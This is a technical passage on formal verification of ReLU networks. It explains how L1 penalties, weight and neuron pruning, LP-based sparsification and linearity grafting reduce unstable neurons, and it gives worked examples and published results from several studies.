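Nothing in this rule stops a weight at zero. Take a weight of 0.0004 that makes no difference to the loss, so that g = 0, and let ηλ be 0.001 again. The next step moves the weight to −0.0006, the one after that moves it back to 0.0004, and it keeps alternating between the two until training ends. In practice g also varies between batches of images, which adds noise. Such a weight has almost no effect on the network, but because it isn't exactly zero, it still adds an entry to the mixed-integer program.

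Xiao and colleagues set the cut-off at 10⁻³. They give no reason for the value, but it fits their training method. They used Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a typical step is no larger than about the learning rate η, which they set to 10⁻⁴. A useless weight should therefore end up within a few ten-thousandths of zero, below the cut-off. The cut did no visible harm to accuracy, which went from 99.00% to 98.99% on ordinary inputs and from 95.25% to 95.38% under a strong attack.

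### How the penalty makes neurons stable

The penalty also acts on the neurons' ranges. Write ‖w‖₁ for the L1 norm of a neuron's incoming weights, the sum of their absolute values. The first-layer range given earlier is then

w·x + b ± ε‖w‖₁,

so the neuron is stable exactly when |w·x + b| ≥ ε‖w‖₁. For a fully connected first layer, the penalty adds up these L1 norms. Apart from the factor λ, it is therefore the total width of the layer's ranges divided by 2ε, and lowering one lowers the other.

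Narrower ranges alone do not guarantee more stable neurons, because smaller weights also move the centre of the range. Halving both a neuron's weights and its bias, for example, would halve both sides of the inequality and leave the neuron's stability unchanged. The penalty helps because the formula above applies it only to the weights. As a neuron's weights shrink towards zero, the centre of its range approaches b and the width approaches zero, so the neuron must become stable at some point unless b is zero.

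On a given image, weight i adds wᵢxᵢ to the centre of the range and ε|wᵢ| to its half-width. Most pixels of an MNIST image are black, with value 0. A weight on a black pixel widens the range without moving its centre, so removing that weight can only help on that image.

In deeper layers the narrowing compounds, as the formula of Lastruccio and colleagues showed. Applied layer by layer, that formula implies that no half-width in layer k can exceed

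ε·N₁·N₂·…·Nₖ,

where Nⱼ is the largest L1 norm of any neuron's incoming weights in layer j. With ε = 0.1 and three layers whose largest norm is 4, the bound is 6.4. If the norm falls to 3 in each layer, the bound falls to 2.7.

This describes a real verifier better in some layers than in others, because the verifier's linear programs give tighter ranges than interval arithmetic does. For Xiao and colleagues' MNIST network with the L1 penalty and both kinds of pruning, the second layer had 188.44 unstable neurons per image under interval arithmetic and 185.30 under the verifier. In the third layer, the counts were 69.96 and 31.73.

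Zeroing a weight can also widen the true range. In the earlier example, two neurons compute x′ + 2 and 2 − x′, and a third adds them and always gets 4. If pruning cuts the connection from the second neuron, the sum becomes x′ + 2, which varies between 2 and 3. The interval-arithmetic range narrows from a width of 2 to 1, but the true range grows from a single point to a width of 1 because the x′ terms no longer cancel. Beyond the first layer, then, the argument describes a tendency, and the drop in unstable neurons that Xiao and colleagues measured is better evidence for it.

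### The example neuron after pruning

The neuron from the first section had weights (0.6, −0.3, 0.05, −0.05), bias −0.085 and, around the image (0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.1, the range [−0.005, 0.195]. Setting the two small weights to zero leaves the pre-activation at x unchanged, at

0.30 − 0.12 − 0.085 = 0.095,

because their contributions had cancelled. The L1 norm falls from 1.0 to 0.9, so the half-width falls from 0.1 to 0.09 and the range becomes [0.005, 0.185]. The neuron is now active for every input in the box. Its binary variable goes, and only one equation with two weights remains.

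The two weights have opposite signs and sit on equal inputs, so their contributions cancel and zeroing both leaves the centre unchanged. Zeroing only the positive one would lower the centre to 0.07 and give the range [−0.025, 0.165], which extends further below zero than before. Zeroing only the negative one would give [0.025, 0.215], and the neuron would be stable. The result is also specific to this image. If the first input were 0.45 instead of 0.5, the pruned neuron's range would be [−0.025, 0.155] and the verifier would need the binary variable again.

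An L1 penalty also shrinks the large weights. If it had lowered all four weights by 0.05 in absolute value, to (0.55, −0.25, 0, 0), the centre would be 0.09, the half-width 0.08 and the range [0.01, 0.17], a little further from zero than after plain pruning.

### Choosing λ

Even a λ as small as 2·10⁻⁵ can matter, because the penalty adds up over every weight. Xiao and colleagues' MNIST network has about 166,000 weights. If their average absolute value were 0.01, the penalty would be 0.033, about the loss on an image for which the network gives the correct digit a probability of 97%. With λ ten times larger, the penalty would be 0.33, about the loss at a probability of 72%. Training could then lower the sum of loss and penalty by giving up accuracy for smaller weights. In the extreme case, all the weights are zero and the network gives the same answer for every image, which makes it perfectly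 robust and easy to verify but correct on only about one digit in ten.

Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020) saw the milder form of this in *Verification of Neural Networks*, using a related penalty on one scale factor per neuron instead of on each weight. Their smaller MNIST network reached 98.2% accuracy without the penalty and 98.4% with λ = 10⁻⁴, but only 96.1% with λ = 0.1. Its robustness, measured with a simple attack, also fell from 0.322 to 0.200.

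Xiao and colleagues chose λ by line search, training the network with different values and keeping the highest one that did not hurt accuracy on the test set. This was 2·10⁻⁵ on MNIST and 1·10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 value is probably lower because the task is harder and the network needs more of its weights. They used the same λ at every perturbation radius. Each candidate needs its own training run, of 70 passes through the data on MNIST and 250 on CIFAR-10, so a fine search takes a lot of computation.

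The criterion has two weaknesses. It uses the test images that later measure the network's accuracy. This is a small concern with one parameter and 10,000 images, but setting some training images aside would easily avoid it. The criterion also does not account for verification time. At the chosen λ, many MNIST queries still timed out before any pruning, so a somewhat larger λ might have raised provable accuracy even if the network misclassified a few more digits. Such a trade can bring large gains. At a high setting, the paper's separate penalty on unstable neurons made verification 65 times faster and lowered test accuracy by one percentage point.

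### Adversarial training as an implicit L1 penalty

Adversarial training already acts on the L1 norm, and a linear model shows why. Take a classifier with two classes that computes w·x + b and chooses by the sign, and let t be +1 or −1 according to the correct class. The margin m = t(w·x + b) is positive when the answer is right. An attacker who may change each input by ε can lower it by exactly ε‖w‖₁, as with the pre-activation of a first-layer neuron. Adversarial training therefore minimises the ordinary loss at the reduced margin

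m − ε‖w‖₁.

One way to limit the damage is to reduce ‖w‖₁, as the L1 penalty does. Xiao and colleagues say that limiting the damage and reducing ‖w‖₁ are equivalent for linear networks. They add that adversarially trained deep networks, including their own, often have many layers with few nonzero weights.

The equivalence is loose because the norm is inside the loss. With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the reduced margin, the pressure to shrink ‖w‖₁ is ε times the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class on the attacked image. This pressure fades once the model classifies attacked images correctly and confidently, while the pressure from an explicit penalty stays at λ throughout training.

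The implicit penalty was far too weak for verification, because Xiao and colleagues' MNIST network was almost impossible to verify without the explicit penalty. Adding the explicit penalty removed two thirds of the unstable neurons and barely changed accuracy under a strong attack (95.04% before, 95.25% after), so most of the instability was not helping the network resist the attack. Besides the implicit penalty's fading pull, the network's depth probably matters. The attack exploits only changes that reach the final output, so weights can stay large where later layers cancel their effects. Adversarial training also uses ordinary gradient steps, which leave weights near zero without setting them to zero.

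### Magnitude pruning to a target fraction

With a fixed cut-off, the engineer chooses how small a weight must be and accepts whatever number of zeros results. A cut-off of 10⁻³ would not have touched the two weights of 0.05 in the example neuron. Magnitude pruning usually works the other way round: the engineer chooses the share of weights to remove, and that determines the threshold. Guidotti and colleagues give the procedure as follows:

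1. Train the network as usual.
2. Collect the weights of all layers and sort them by absolute value.
3. Take as threshold the value below which the chosen share of the weights lies.
4. Set every weight below the threshold to zero.
5. Train the remaining weights again for a while, which is called fine-tuning, to recover lost accuracy.

They tested it on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with ordinary training, a radius of 0.1 and a limit of 600 seconds per query. The three verifiers were Marabou, MIPVerify (the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues) and ERAN, which combines fast approximate bounds with a MILP solver. The table shows their smaller MNIST network, with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons. The last column gives the average time of ERAN's incomplete mode, which skips the MILP solver.

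| Weights removed | Weights left | Accuracy | Marabou, solved of 19 | MIPVerify, solved of 20 | ERAN, solved of 20 | ERAN incomplete (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 52,896 | 98.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.12 |
| 50% | 26,448 | 98.4% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 70% | 15,869 | 98.3% | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 5,290 | 98.2% | 8 | 5 | 14 | 0.23 |

Accuracy hardly changed, and the incomplete verifier's running time fell almost in proportion to the number of weights. The exact verifiers improved little until 90% of the weights had been removed. On a network with twice as many neurons in each hidden layer, MIPVerify and ERAN solved none of the MNIST queries even with 90% of the weights removed, while Marabou solved nine.

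Magnitude pruning removes the weights that contribute least to the L1 norm. In the example neuron, the smallest half of the weights make up only a tenth of the norm, so pruning them narrows the range by only a tenth. Many neurons therefore probably stay unstable until the threshold is high enough to remove fairly large weights.

Guidotti and colleagues also ran into numerical problems. On the smaller MNIST network with 90% of its weights removed, MIPVerify returned invalid numbers for some queries. Its developers confirmed that the sparse matrices were badly conditioned for Gurobi, so small rounding errors could grow into large ones. On some other networks, mostly ones trained with the penalty on scale factors, Marabou immediately reported that no counterexample existed. The researchers attributed this to numerical instability too, and counted all these cases as unsolved. They were right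 to be careful, because wrongly reporting that no counterexample exists amounts to a false proof. When a proof for a pruned network arrives suspiciously fast, it is worth running an attack to look for a counterexample.

#### One threshold or one per layer

Guidotti and colleagues used one threshold for the whole network, while Pham and colleagues removed the same share of weights from every layer. The choice matters because layers differ greatly in size. In the smaller network above, the first layer has 784 × 64 = 50,176 of the 52,896 weights and the output layer has 160. Removing 90% from each layer would leave the output layer with 16 weights to tell ten classes apart. A single threshold removes a smaller share of the output layer if its weights are larger than the first layer's, as they often are, because common initialisation methods give smaller starting weights to neurons with many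 inputs. But a single threshold can also remove nearly all of a layer whose weights are small, letting little information through, and a fixed share per layer prevents this.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) avoided part of the problem in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* by pruning the convolutional layers but not the fully connected ones.

#### One pass or several

An engineer can remove the target share of weights all at once or in rounds, with training in between. Pham and colleagues pruned all at once when they did not retrain, and in five rounds of five epochs each when they did (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Li and colleagues used 16 rounds, each of which removed 20% of the remaining weights. That leaves 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, of the original weights.

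A pruned network can be retrained by fine-tuning, which continues from the current weights, or by rewinding, which resets the surviving weights to their values before training and trains the smaller network from scratch. Li and colleagues found rewinding better throughout, and accuracy with fine-tuning tended to collapse at the third round. However, they reset the learning rate after each round only for the rewound networks, which may explain some of the difference. Rewinding is slow because 16 rounds of 200 epochs add up to 3,200 epochs for one network.

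Li and colleagues tested a seven-layer convolutional network with β-CROWN, a GPU verifier and the forerunner of α,β-CROWN. They verified 200 images per dataset, allowing up to 300 seconds for each. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the verifier proved 1.5% of images robust for the adversarially trained dense network and 23.5% for the network with 3% of its convolutional weights left. The average verification time fell from 278.9 to 135.3 seconds. Accuracy under attack also fell, from 68.6% to 55.4%, so the gain came from easier proofs rather than a more robust network. Ordinary accuracy dropped by 20 percentage points.

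This is direct evidence that pruning weights and then retraining can help a GPU verifier, even though such a verifier gains nothing from the zeros themselves. Li and colleagues found that the share of unstable neurons generally fell as they removed more weights, which would explain the shorter times.

With certified training, pruning raised verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.0% to 50.1% and ordinary accuracy from 54.1% to 61.0%, with 13% of the weights left. These figures are averages over five training runs, whereas those for adversarial training come from one. For both kinds of training, Li and colleagues verified the network after every round and reported the best result, which biases the results somewhat in favor of the pruned networks, especially with only 200 images. The verification times for certified training are of little use because the table gives the same values, to the hundredth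 of a second, for two different datasets, which looks like a copying error.

#### Is size the right criterion?

Removing the smallest weights works surprisingly well for a crude rule, which ignores that a small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on a tiny one. Pham and colleagues got clearly worse results when they removed weights at random, and the gap grew at higher pruning rates. Li and colleagues compared magnitude pruning with three methods that estimate how much each weight matters to the loss. With certified training, magnitude pruning matched or beat all three in verified accuracy on every dataset. With adversarial training, the results were mixed. HYDRA, a method that learns which weights to keep, reached 41.5% verified accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, while magnitude pruning reached 31.0%.

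Pham and colleagues chose magnitude pruning in 2025 because it takes little computation and has worked well in practice. They left more elaborate criteria to later work.

### Choosing the zeros with a linear program

Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, choose the zeros by optimisation. The name stands for verification-friendly neural network. Their method takes a network that has finished training and a set of validation images, and replaces the weights of one layer at a time with new ones that have as many zeros as possible. The new weights W̃ and biases b̃ of the layer must meet these conditions on every validation image:

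- Each neuron in the layer stays active if it was active and inactive if it was inactive, and the same holds for the neurons in later layers.
- Each output of the layer stays within a tolerance τ of its old value.
- The network still chooses the correct class, if required by a fixed margin.

Minimising the number of nonzero weights is a hard optimisation problem, so the method minimises the sum of the absolute values of W̃ and b̃ instead. This gives a linear program, because the layer's inputs are known for each validation image and fixing which neurons are active turns every ReLU into either zero or the identity. After solving the program for the first hidden layer, the method freezes that layer and moves on to the next.

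The case τ = 0 shows why the program produces zeros. The layer's outputs on the validation images must then stay the same, so the conditions on later layers hold automatically and the program splits into one small linear program per neuron. A first-layer neuron on MNIST has 785 parameters (784 weights and a bias), and 200 validation images give it 200 conditions to meet. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more nonzero variables than conditions, so at least 585 of the neuron's parameters can be zero.

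The sum of absolute values stands in for the number of nonzero weights, but in the first layer it also measures the width of the neurons' ranges. The program therefore makes these ranges as narrow as it can while keeping the behaviour on the validation images. Magnitude pruning doesn't directly minimize their width.

Baninajjar and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and two medical datasets, CHB-MIT (brain recordings for detecting epileptic seizures) and MIT-BIH (heart recordings for detecting irregular heartbeats). For the medical data, they trained a separate small convolutional network for each patient, 23 in CHB-MIT and 14 in MIT-BIH. They used two incomplete verifiers, ERAN and their own SafeDeep. The table shows the share of 200 MNIST test images that ERAN proved robust, with τ = 0.

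| Hidden layers | Original, radius 0.02 | New weights, radius 0.02 | Original, radius 0.03 | New weights, radius 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 50 | 68.5% | 85.5% | 22.5% | 75.5% |
| 5 × 100 | 13.5% | 74.5% | 0.5% | 38% |
| 8 × 200 | 0.5% | 22% | 0% | 3% |

The paper reports proving robustness for up to 76 times as many inputs as with the original networks on MNIST, 24 times as many on CHB-MIT and 34 times as many on MIT-BIH. The absolute gains are large, but the ratios exaggerate them because they are highest where the original network had almost no proofs. The factor of 76 comes from the middle row at radius 0.03, where the count rose from 1 image to 76.

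The gains over magnitude pruning were up to 46 times on MNIST, 19 on CHB-MIT and 27 on MIT-BIH, and the gains over a method that trains for sparsity were up to 51 times on MNIST. The magnitude baseline on the medical data was a simple threshold that zeroed 40 to 50% of the weights and biases. Baninajjar and colleagues seem not to have retrained after pruning, so the baseline is probably weaker than the procedure of Guidotti and colleagues. When they pruned it to the same sparsity as their own networks on CHB-MIT, its accuracy fell to 68.4%, compared with 85.7% for the original networks and 82.5% for the optimised ones.

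A separate comparison on MNIST used nine networks that another group had pruned by magnitude, layer by layer, at rates from 10% to 90%. ERAN could not prove more about them than about the unpruned network. This fits the L1-norm explanation, since removing the smallest weights leaves most of the norm in place.

Because the verifiers were incomplete, these results do not show whether the networks became more robust or only easier to analyse. Baninajjar and colleagues checked this on the smallest network with Marabou, an exact verifier. They ran 1,800 queries, one for each pairing of 200 images with nine wrong classes, with a limit of 600 seconds. Marabou proved robustness in 41 queries on the original network and in 1,237 on the new one, and timeouts fell from 954 to 288. In 269 queries the original network had a counterexample and the new one provably had none, and the reverse never happened.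 So on this network the method improved both robustness and ease of verification. On larger networks more than 75% of the queries timed out, so the exact check could not establish whether the same was true of them.

The conditions hold only on the validation images, although the paper's title refers to hard robustness guarantees. On any other image, the new layer may give different outputs, neurons may switch on or off, and the class may change. This risk depends on the tolerance τ. A larger τ gives the program more freedom and produces more zeros. For the 2 × 50 network, raising τ left accuracy roughly unchanged and increased the share of proved images by up to 13%. For a much larger network, accuracy was above 90% with τ at 0 or 10% of each neuron's value, but fell to about 80% at 30%. Baninajjar and colleagues attribute the drop to having too few validation images for a network of that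 size, and a larger validation set did improve accuracy. However, more images also add conditions to the program, which leaves less room for zeros.

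## Removing whole neurons

Zeroing weights shortens the verifier's equations but often leaves every neuron in place. When Guidotti and colleagues removed 90% of the weights from their smaller MNIST network, all 112 hidden neurons remained, and each could still need a binary variable. *Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) notes that sparse weights do not necessarily make neurons stable, especially in convolutional networks.

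Removing a neuron means replacing its ReLU with zero or with the identity, h = y. The verifier can then treat the neuron as stably inactive or stably active, without a binary variable, but the network's output may change. Using zero causes an error of |y| in the neuron's output whenever the neuron would have been active, and using the identity does the same whenever it would have been inactive. For the example neuron, y ranged over [−0.005, 0.195] around its image, so there the identity is off by at most 0.005 and zero by up to 0.195.

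### Counting how often a neuron is active

The ReLU pruning in the experiment of Xiao and colleagues picks neurons by their activity on the training images:

1. Run the training images through the trained network and count, for each neuron, how many make it active.
2. If the neuron is active on fewer than 10% of them, replace its ReLU by zero.
3. If it is inactive on fewer than 10% of them, replace its ReLU by the identity.

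If a neuron is never active on the training images, replacing it with zero does not change the network's output on those images. The same is true of replacing an always active neuron with the identity function. The 10% cut-off extends this to neurons that are nearly always active or nearly always inactive, on the expectation that the network's behaviour will change only slightly. Xiao and colleagues call this cut-off conservative.

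On MNIST, the rule removed nearly half of the unstable neurons and about halved verification time. Ordinary accuracy fell only from 98.99% to 98.94%, and accuracy under a strong attack from 95.38% to 95.12%. The share of images that the verifier showed to be misclassified or vulnerable rose from 5.07% to 5.55%, perhaps partly because the verifier timed out on fewer images.

The rule depends only on how often a neuron is active, not on how large its output is. MNIST has ten digits in roughly equal numbers, so a neuron active on 80% of sevens and no other digits is active on about 8% of the images. The rule would remove it even if it were the network's best evidence for a seven. The accuracy figures suggest that this network had enough other neurons to make up for such losses. With a hundred classes, a neuron active on a single class would be active on only 1% of the images, so a 10% cut-off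 would be much riskier.

How often a neuron is active across images also differs from whether it is stable around one image. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is near 2 on half of the training images and near −2 on the other half. The rule keeps this neuron because it is active half the time, yet it may be stable around every image and never need a binary variable. A neuron whose pre-activation stays close to −0.05 is almost never active but may be unstable around every image. The rule removes this second neuron, which helps verification, but it does so based only on how often the neuron is active, without computing the range of its pre-activation.

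### Pruning by batch-normalisation scale

Guidotti and colleagues chose neurons by a number that training itself adjusts. Many networks contain batch normalisation, a step between the weighted sum and the ReLU that keeps each neuron's pre-activation at a similar scale throughout training. It subtracts the neuron's mean pre-activation μ, divides by the standard deviation s, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β:

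ŷ = γ·(y − μ)/s + β.

The ReLU then acts on ŷ instead of y. During training, μ and s come from the current batch of images. Afterwards they are fixed at averages collected during training.

Dividing by s removes the original scale, so ŷ varies across images with a standard deviation of |γ|. If γ is close to zero, the neuron gives almost the same output for every image and carries almost no information to the next layer. The size of the neuron's weights is a poor measure of how much ŷ varies, because doubling all the weights and the bias doubles y, μ and s and leaves ŷ unchanged.

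The procedure is as follows:

1. Train with the penalty λ·Σ|γ| added to the loss, where the sum runs over the hidden neurons. As with the L1 penalty on weights, this pushes the scales of the least useful neurons towards zero.
2. Sort the neurons by |γ| and delete the chosen share with the smallest values, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights.
3. Fine-tune the remaining network to recover accuracy.
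4. Merge the normalisation into the weights and biases, so that the verifier receives an ordinary ReLU network.

Merging works because the normalisation is linear once μ and s are fixed. Substituting y = w·x + b gives new weights and a new bias:

w′ = (γ/s)·w and b′ = (γ/s)·(b − μ) + β.

For example, suppose a neuron has weights w = (0.6, −0.3) and bias b = −0.1, followed by batch normalization with mean μ = 0.1, divisor s = 0.5, scale γ = 0.8 and shift β = 0.2. The factor γ/s is 1.6, so the merged neuron has weights w′ = (0.96, −0.48) and bias b′ = 1.6 × (−0.2) + 0.2 = −0.12. On the input (0.5, 0.4), the original neuron computes y = 0.08, which batch normalization turns into ŷ = 0.8 × (−0.02)/0.5 + 0.2 = 0.168. The merged neuron computes 0.48 − 0.192 − 0.12 = 0.168 in one step. Apart from rounding, merging doesn't change the network's output, and it removes one equation per neuron from the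 verification problem.

Fine-tuning a network after removing neurons can make it very different from the original. Pham and colleagues searched pruned copies of a network for adversarial examples. Fine-tuning helped when individual weights had been removed, but it made copies with whole neurons removed less useful, because fewer of their adversarial examples also worked on the original dense network.

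### Neurons left without connections

Weight pruning can also leave a neuron with no incoming or no outgoing weights. A neuron with no outgoing weights can be deleted, since it doesn't affect the network's output. If a neuron has no incoming weights, its pre-activation is just its bias b, and its output is the constant max(b, 0). It can be deleted after adding v·max(b, 0) to the bias of each neuron in the next layer, where v is the weight that connected the two. Neither deletion adds any error beyond that caused by pruning the weights. Each deletion also removes the neuron's remaining connections to neighbouring layers, which can leave other neurons without incoming or outgoing weights.

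Zeroing one filter's weights in a convolutional layer can remove many neurons at once, because the filter uses the same few weights at every position of the image. The first layer of Xiao and colleagues' MNIST network has 16 filters, each with 16 weights and an output at 14 × 14 positions, so zeroing one filter removes 196 neurons.

Emptying whole neurons is harder in fully connected networks. In the smaller network of Guidotti and colleagues, each first-layer neuron has 784 incoming and 32 outgoing weights. Removing 90% of the network's weights with a single threshold emptied none of its 112 neurons, and most of the zeros fell in the large first layer. The penalty that Cacciola and colleagues used pushes all the weights of a neuron to zero together, which empties neurons more reliably.

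### Fewer neurons or fewer weights

Guidotti and colleagues compared neuron removal with weight pruning. They pruned the smaller and the larger network for each dataset with each method at three levels, then ran the same three verifiers on about 20 queries per network, again with a limit of 600 seconds. The table gives results for the smaller MNIST network at the strongest level of each method.

| Version | Neurons | Weights | Accuracy | Robustness under attack | Marabou, solved | MIPVerify, solved | ERAN, solved |
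|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 112 | 52,896 | 98.2% | 0.322 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% of weights removed | 112 | 5,290 | 98.2% | 0.346 | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Neurons removed | 27 | 9,624 | 95.1% | 0.170 | 18 | 16 | 20 |

Each exact verifier solved more queries on the version with 27 neurons than on the weight-pruned one, even though the 27-neuron version has almost twice as many weights. This is probably because the search is smaller. With 112 unstable neurons there are up to 2¹¹², or about 5 × 10³³, combinations of active and inactive neurons, while with 27 there are at most 134 million.

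The weights also make verification less difficult than you might expect from their number. The counts in the table are consistent only with a first hidden layer of 12 neurons, which accounts for 9,408 of the 9,624 weights. These weights appear only in 12 equations whose variables are all input pixels. Interval arithmetic already gives exact ranges for those equations, and their weights add no cases to the search.

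ERAN's incomplete mode, by contrast, ran faster on the weight-pruned networks. It passes bounds through the layers once without splitting into cases, so its time depends mainly on how many weights it has to process. The weight-pruned network took 0.23 seconds. At the same time per weight, the version with 27 neurons would take about 0.4 seconds.

Removing neurons hurt the network much more than pruning weights did. The error rate rose from 1.8% to 4.9% and robustness under attack fell by almost half, while weight pruning left accuracy unchanged and robustness slightly higher. The penalty on the scales may have caused much of this damage, since a large λ had already lowered both accuracy and robustness without any deletions. In some of the additional solved queries, the verifier may have found a counterexample rather than proved robustness, because a less robust network has more counterexamples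 at a given radius and a verifier can stop as soon as it finds one.

Halving the larger network from 224 neurons to 112 hardly helped the verifiers. The unpruned smaller network also had 112 neurons, and none of the tools had solved a single query on it. The verifiers' success depended on how many neurons remained, and a network of this kind had to shrink to a few dozen before most queries finished within ten minutes.

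The numerical failures of MIPVerify and Marabou in this study could have arisen in at least two ways. Weight pruning can leave two neurons that depend on nearly the same few inputs, so that their equations are almost multiples of each other. A solver that combines them divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies rounding errors. The scale penalty can also leave a neuron with a tiny γ. Merging multiplies all its weights by γ/s, so its equation may have coefficients hundreds of times smaller than those of its neighbours. Guidotti and colleagues did not trace the Marabou failures to a single cause, but deleting neurons with a tiny γ, or at least checking the range of the merged weights, removes one possible source.

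### Replacing unstable neurons by linear ones

Neither activity counts nor batch-normalisation scales measure whether a neuron is unstable, although instability is what makes verification slow. The method of Chen and colleagues, called linearity grafting, uses instability directly, together with how much the network needs the neuron:

1. Train the network with adversarial training.
2. Use α,β-CROWN to count the images around which each neuron is unstable. Rank the neurons by this count and scale the ranks to a score r_u between 0 and 1.
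3. Estimate each neuron's importance from the size of the gradient at its output, and turn these ranks into a score r_s in the same way.
4. Choose the neurons with the highest value of c·r_u − r_s, where c falls from 2 to 0 as more neurons are chosen. This takes unstable neurons first and then gives more weight to unimportance.
5. Replace the ReLU of each chosen neuron by a line, h = a·y + d, with its own trainable slope a and intercept d.
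6. Train the slopes, intercepts and original weights for another 100 epochs.

Grafting replaces a neuron's ReLU with a linear function ax + b, so the neuron adds one linear equation and no binary variable to the verification problem. Replacing the ReLU with zero or the identity is the special case where b = 0 and a is 0 or 1, respectively.

Chen and colleagues verified the first 1,000 test images of each dataset with α,β-CROWN and a limit of 300 seconds. The radius was 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 elsewhere. The table shows each network before and after they grafted half of its neurons.

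| Network | Unstable neurons | Provable accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvBig, MNIST | 31.27% → 5.85% | 0.10% → 82.30% | 99.29% → 98.68% |
| ConvBig, SVHN | 10.78% → 3.11% | 16.70% → 57.80% | 89.71% → 78.75% |
| CNN-B, CIFAR-10 | 15.85% → 5.36% | 37.40% → 50.40% | 79.95% → 74.08% |
| ResNet-4B, CIFAR-10 | 19.94% → 6.03% | 0.80% → 38.10% | 76.69% → 60.13% |
| ConvBig, CIFAR-10 | 17.75% → 4.32% | 1.30% → 39.12% | 84.90% → 62.23% |
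| ConvHuge, CIFAR-10 | out of memory → 4.41% | none → 28.30% | 90.68% → 62.62% |

On MNIST, provable accuracy rose by 82 points, while ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The last row shows a network of 17.2 million parameters that the verifier could not load into 48 GB of graphics memory before grafting. But on the larger CIFAR-10 networks, ordinary accuracy fell by 17 to 28 points, and accuracy under attack also fell, from 68.10% to 47.73% for ConvBig. As in the pruning experiments of Li and colleagues, the network became easier to verify but less robust.

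Average verification time can be misleading in such comparisons. With 30% of its neurons grafted, ResNet-4B had fewer unstable neurons, but the average time rose from 46 to 154 seconds. Chen and colleagues explain that, for some images, the bounds on the original network were so loose that the verifier stopped early. After grafting, it spent longer on these images because they had become feasible enough to attempt.

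#### Which choice matters

Grafting involves two decisions, which neurons to replace and what to put in their place. The first had by far the larger effect. On the CIFAR-10 version of ConvBig, Chen and colleagues grafted half of the neurons under different rules:

| Rule for choosing neurons | Unstable neurons | Provable accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least important (−r_s) | 10.35% | 2.10% | 82.35% |
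| r_u − r_s | 6.39% | 14.50% | 77.88% |
| 2r_u − r_s | 4.32% | 38.90% | 62.15% |
| Most unstable (r_u) | 4.13% | 38.70% | 59.39% |
| c falling from 2 to 0 | 4.32% | 39.12% | 62.23% |

Ordinary neuron pruning, which removes the least important neurons, preserves accuracy but does almost nothing for the verifier. A version that used the same gradient score as r_s reached a provable accuracy of 1.10% on this network. A rule that gives instability twice the weight of importance (c = 2) makes more than a third of the images provable but loses 20 points of accuracy. Intermediate values of c also trade accuracy for provability, and the schedule for c that the method adopts gives almost the same result as fixing c at 2.

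The replacement function had a much smaller effect. On CNN-B, Chen and colleagues chose the neurons in the same way but replaced them with zero instead of a trainable line. Provable accuracy was 48.40% with zero and 50.40% with the line, and ordinary accuracy was 73.19% and 74.08%. The line did better on every measure, but the differences were 20 images out of 1,000 in provable accuracy and less than one percentage point in ordinary accuracy, on a single network. This is consistent with the trained lines being closer to zero than to the identity, since their slopes clustered between 0.1 and 0.3 and their intercepts were around 0.

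Grafting also works together with the measures of Xiao and colleagues. Adding an L1 penalty, small-weight pruning and a penalty on unstable neurons to grafting raised provable accuracy on CNN-B from 50.40% to 52.55% and ordinary accuracy from 74.08% to 76.15%. Any one of the three alone gave most of this gain. Compared with a certified training method from 2020, adversarial training plus grafting gave 2.85 points more provable accuracy and 16 points more ordinary accuracy on the same network, and took 1.13 hours of training instead of 16.26.

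### Making neurons stable during training

A grafted network is no longer a standard ReLU network, so Chen and colleagues had to add support for mixed activations to α,β-CROWN. In *Training for Verification*, Xu, Mozumder and colleagues (2024) aim to increase neuron stability while keeping ordinary ReLUs. They object that linear functions cannot handle complex data and that non-standard networks need special treatment to run and to verify. The need for special treatment is a fair practical objection. The objection about complex data is weaker, because their own method sets neurons to zero, and a zeroed neuron is even less able to handle complex data than one with a trainable linear function.

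They compared three ways to stabilise neurons, each of which estimates the neurons' ranges during training and acts on them:

- The penalty of Xiao and colleagues adds −tanh(1 + l·u) to the loss for each neuron. The term is about −0.995 for a stable neuron with range [1, 2], −0.761 for the example neuron and +0.995 for a neuron with range [−2, 2]. Its slope flattens out for widely unstable neurons, so it acts most strongly on those that a modest change can stabilise.
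- Bias shaping moves the bias just enough to push the nearer end of a range to zero. For the example neuron, raising the bias by 0.005 would give the range [0, 0.2] and make it stably active.
- Stable pruning sets a neuron's weights and bias to zero. It first takes neurons that are already always inactive, then the unstable ones whose upper limit u is closest to zero, a few per cent at a time. Training continues in between, so that the remaining neurons can compensate.

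The ranking in stable pruning makes sense because u is the neuron's largest possible output in the box, and so the largest error that deleting it can cause there. The paper's illustration doesn't follow this ranking. It deletes a neuron with the range [−0.2, 2.2] because the neuron is only 0.2 from being stable, but its output can reach 2.2, so bias shaping would change the network less.

Xu and colleagues tried six methods of estimating the ranges, from observing the training images to the bound propagation used in modern verifiers. They tested all 18 combinations on two fully connected MNIST networks, with two and six hidden layers of 256 neurons, and one convolutional CIFAR-10 network. They ran 50 robustness queries on each trained network with each of three verifiers (α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and nnenum) and averaged over five training runs. They found that 89% of the 2022 competition's benchmarks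 were solvable within 30 seconds, which left little to speed up, so they chose radii near the point where the verifiers switch from mostly proving robustness to mostly finding counterexamples, between 0.012 and 0.02 on MNIST.

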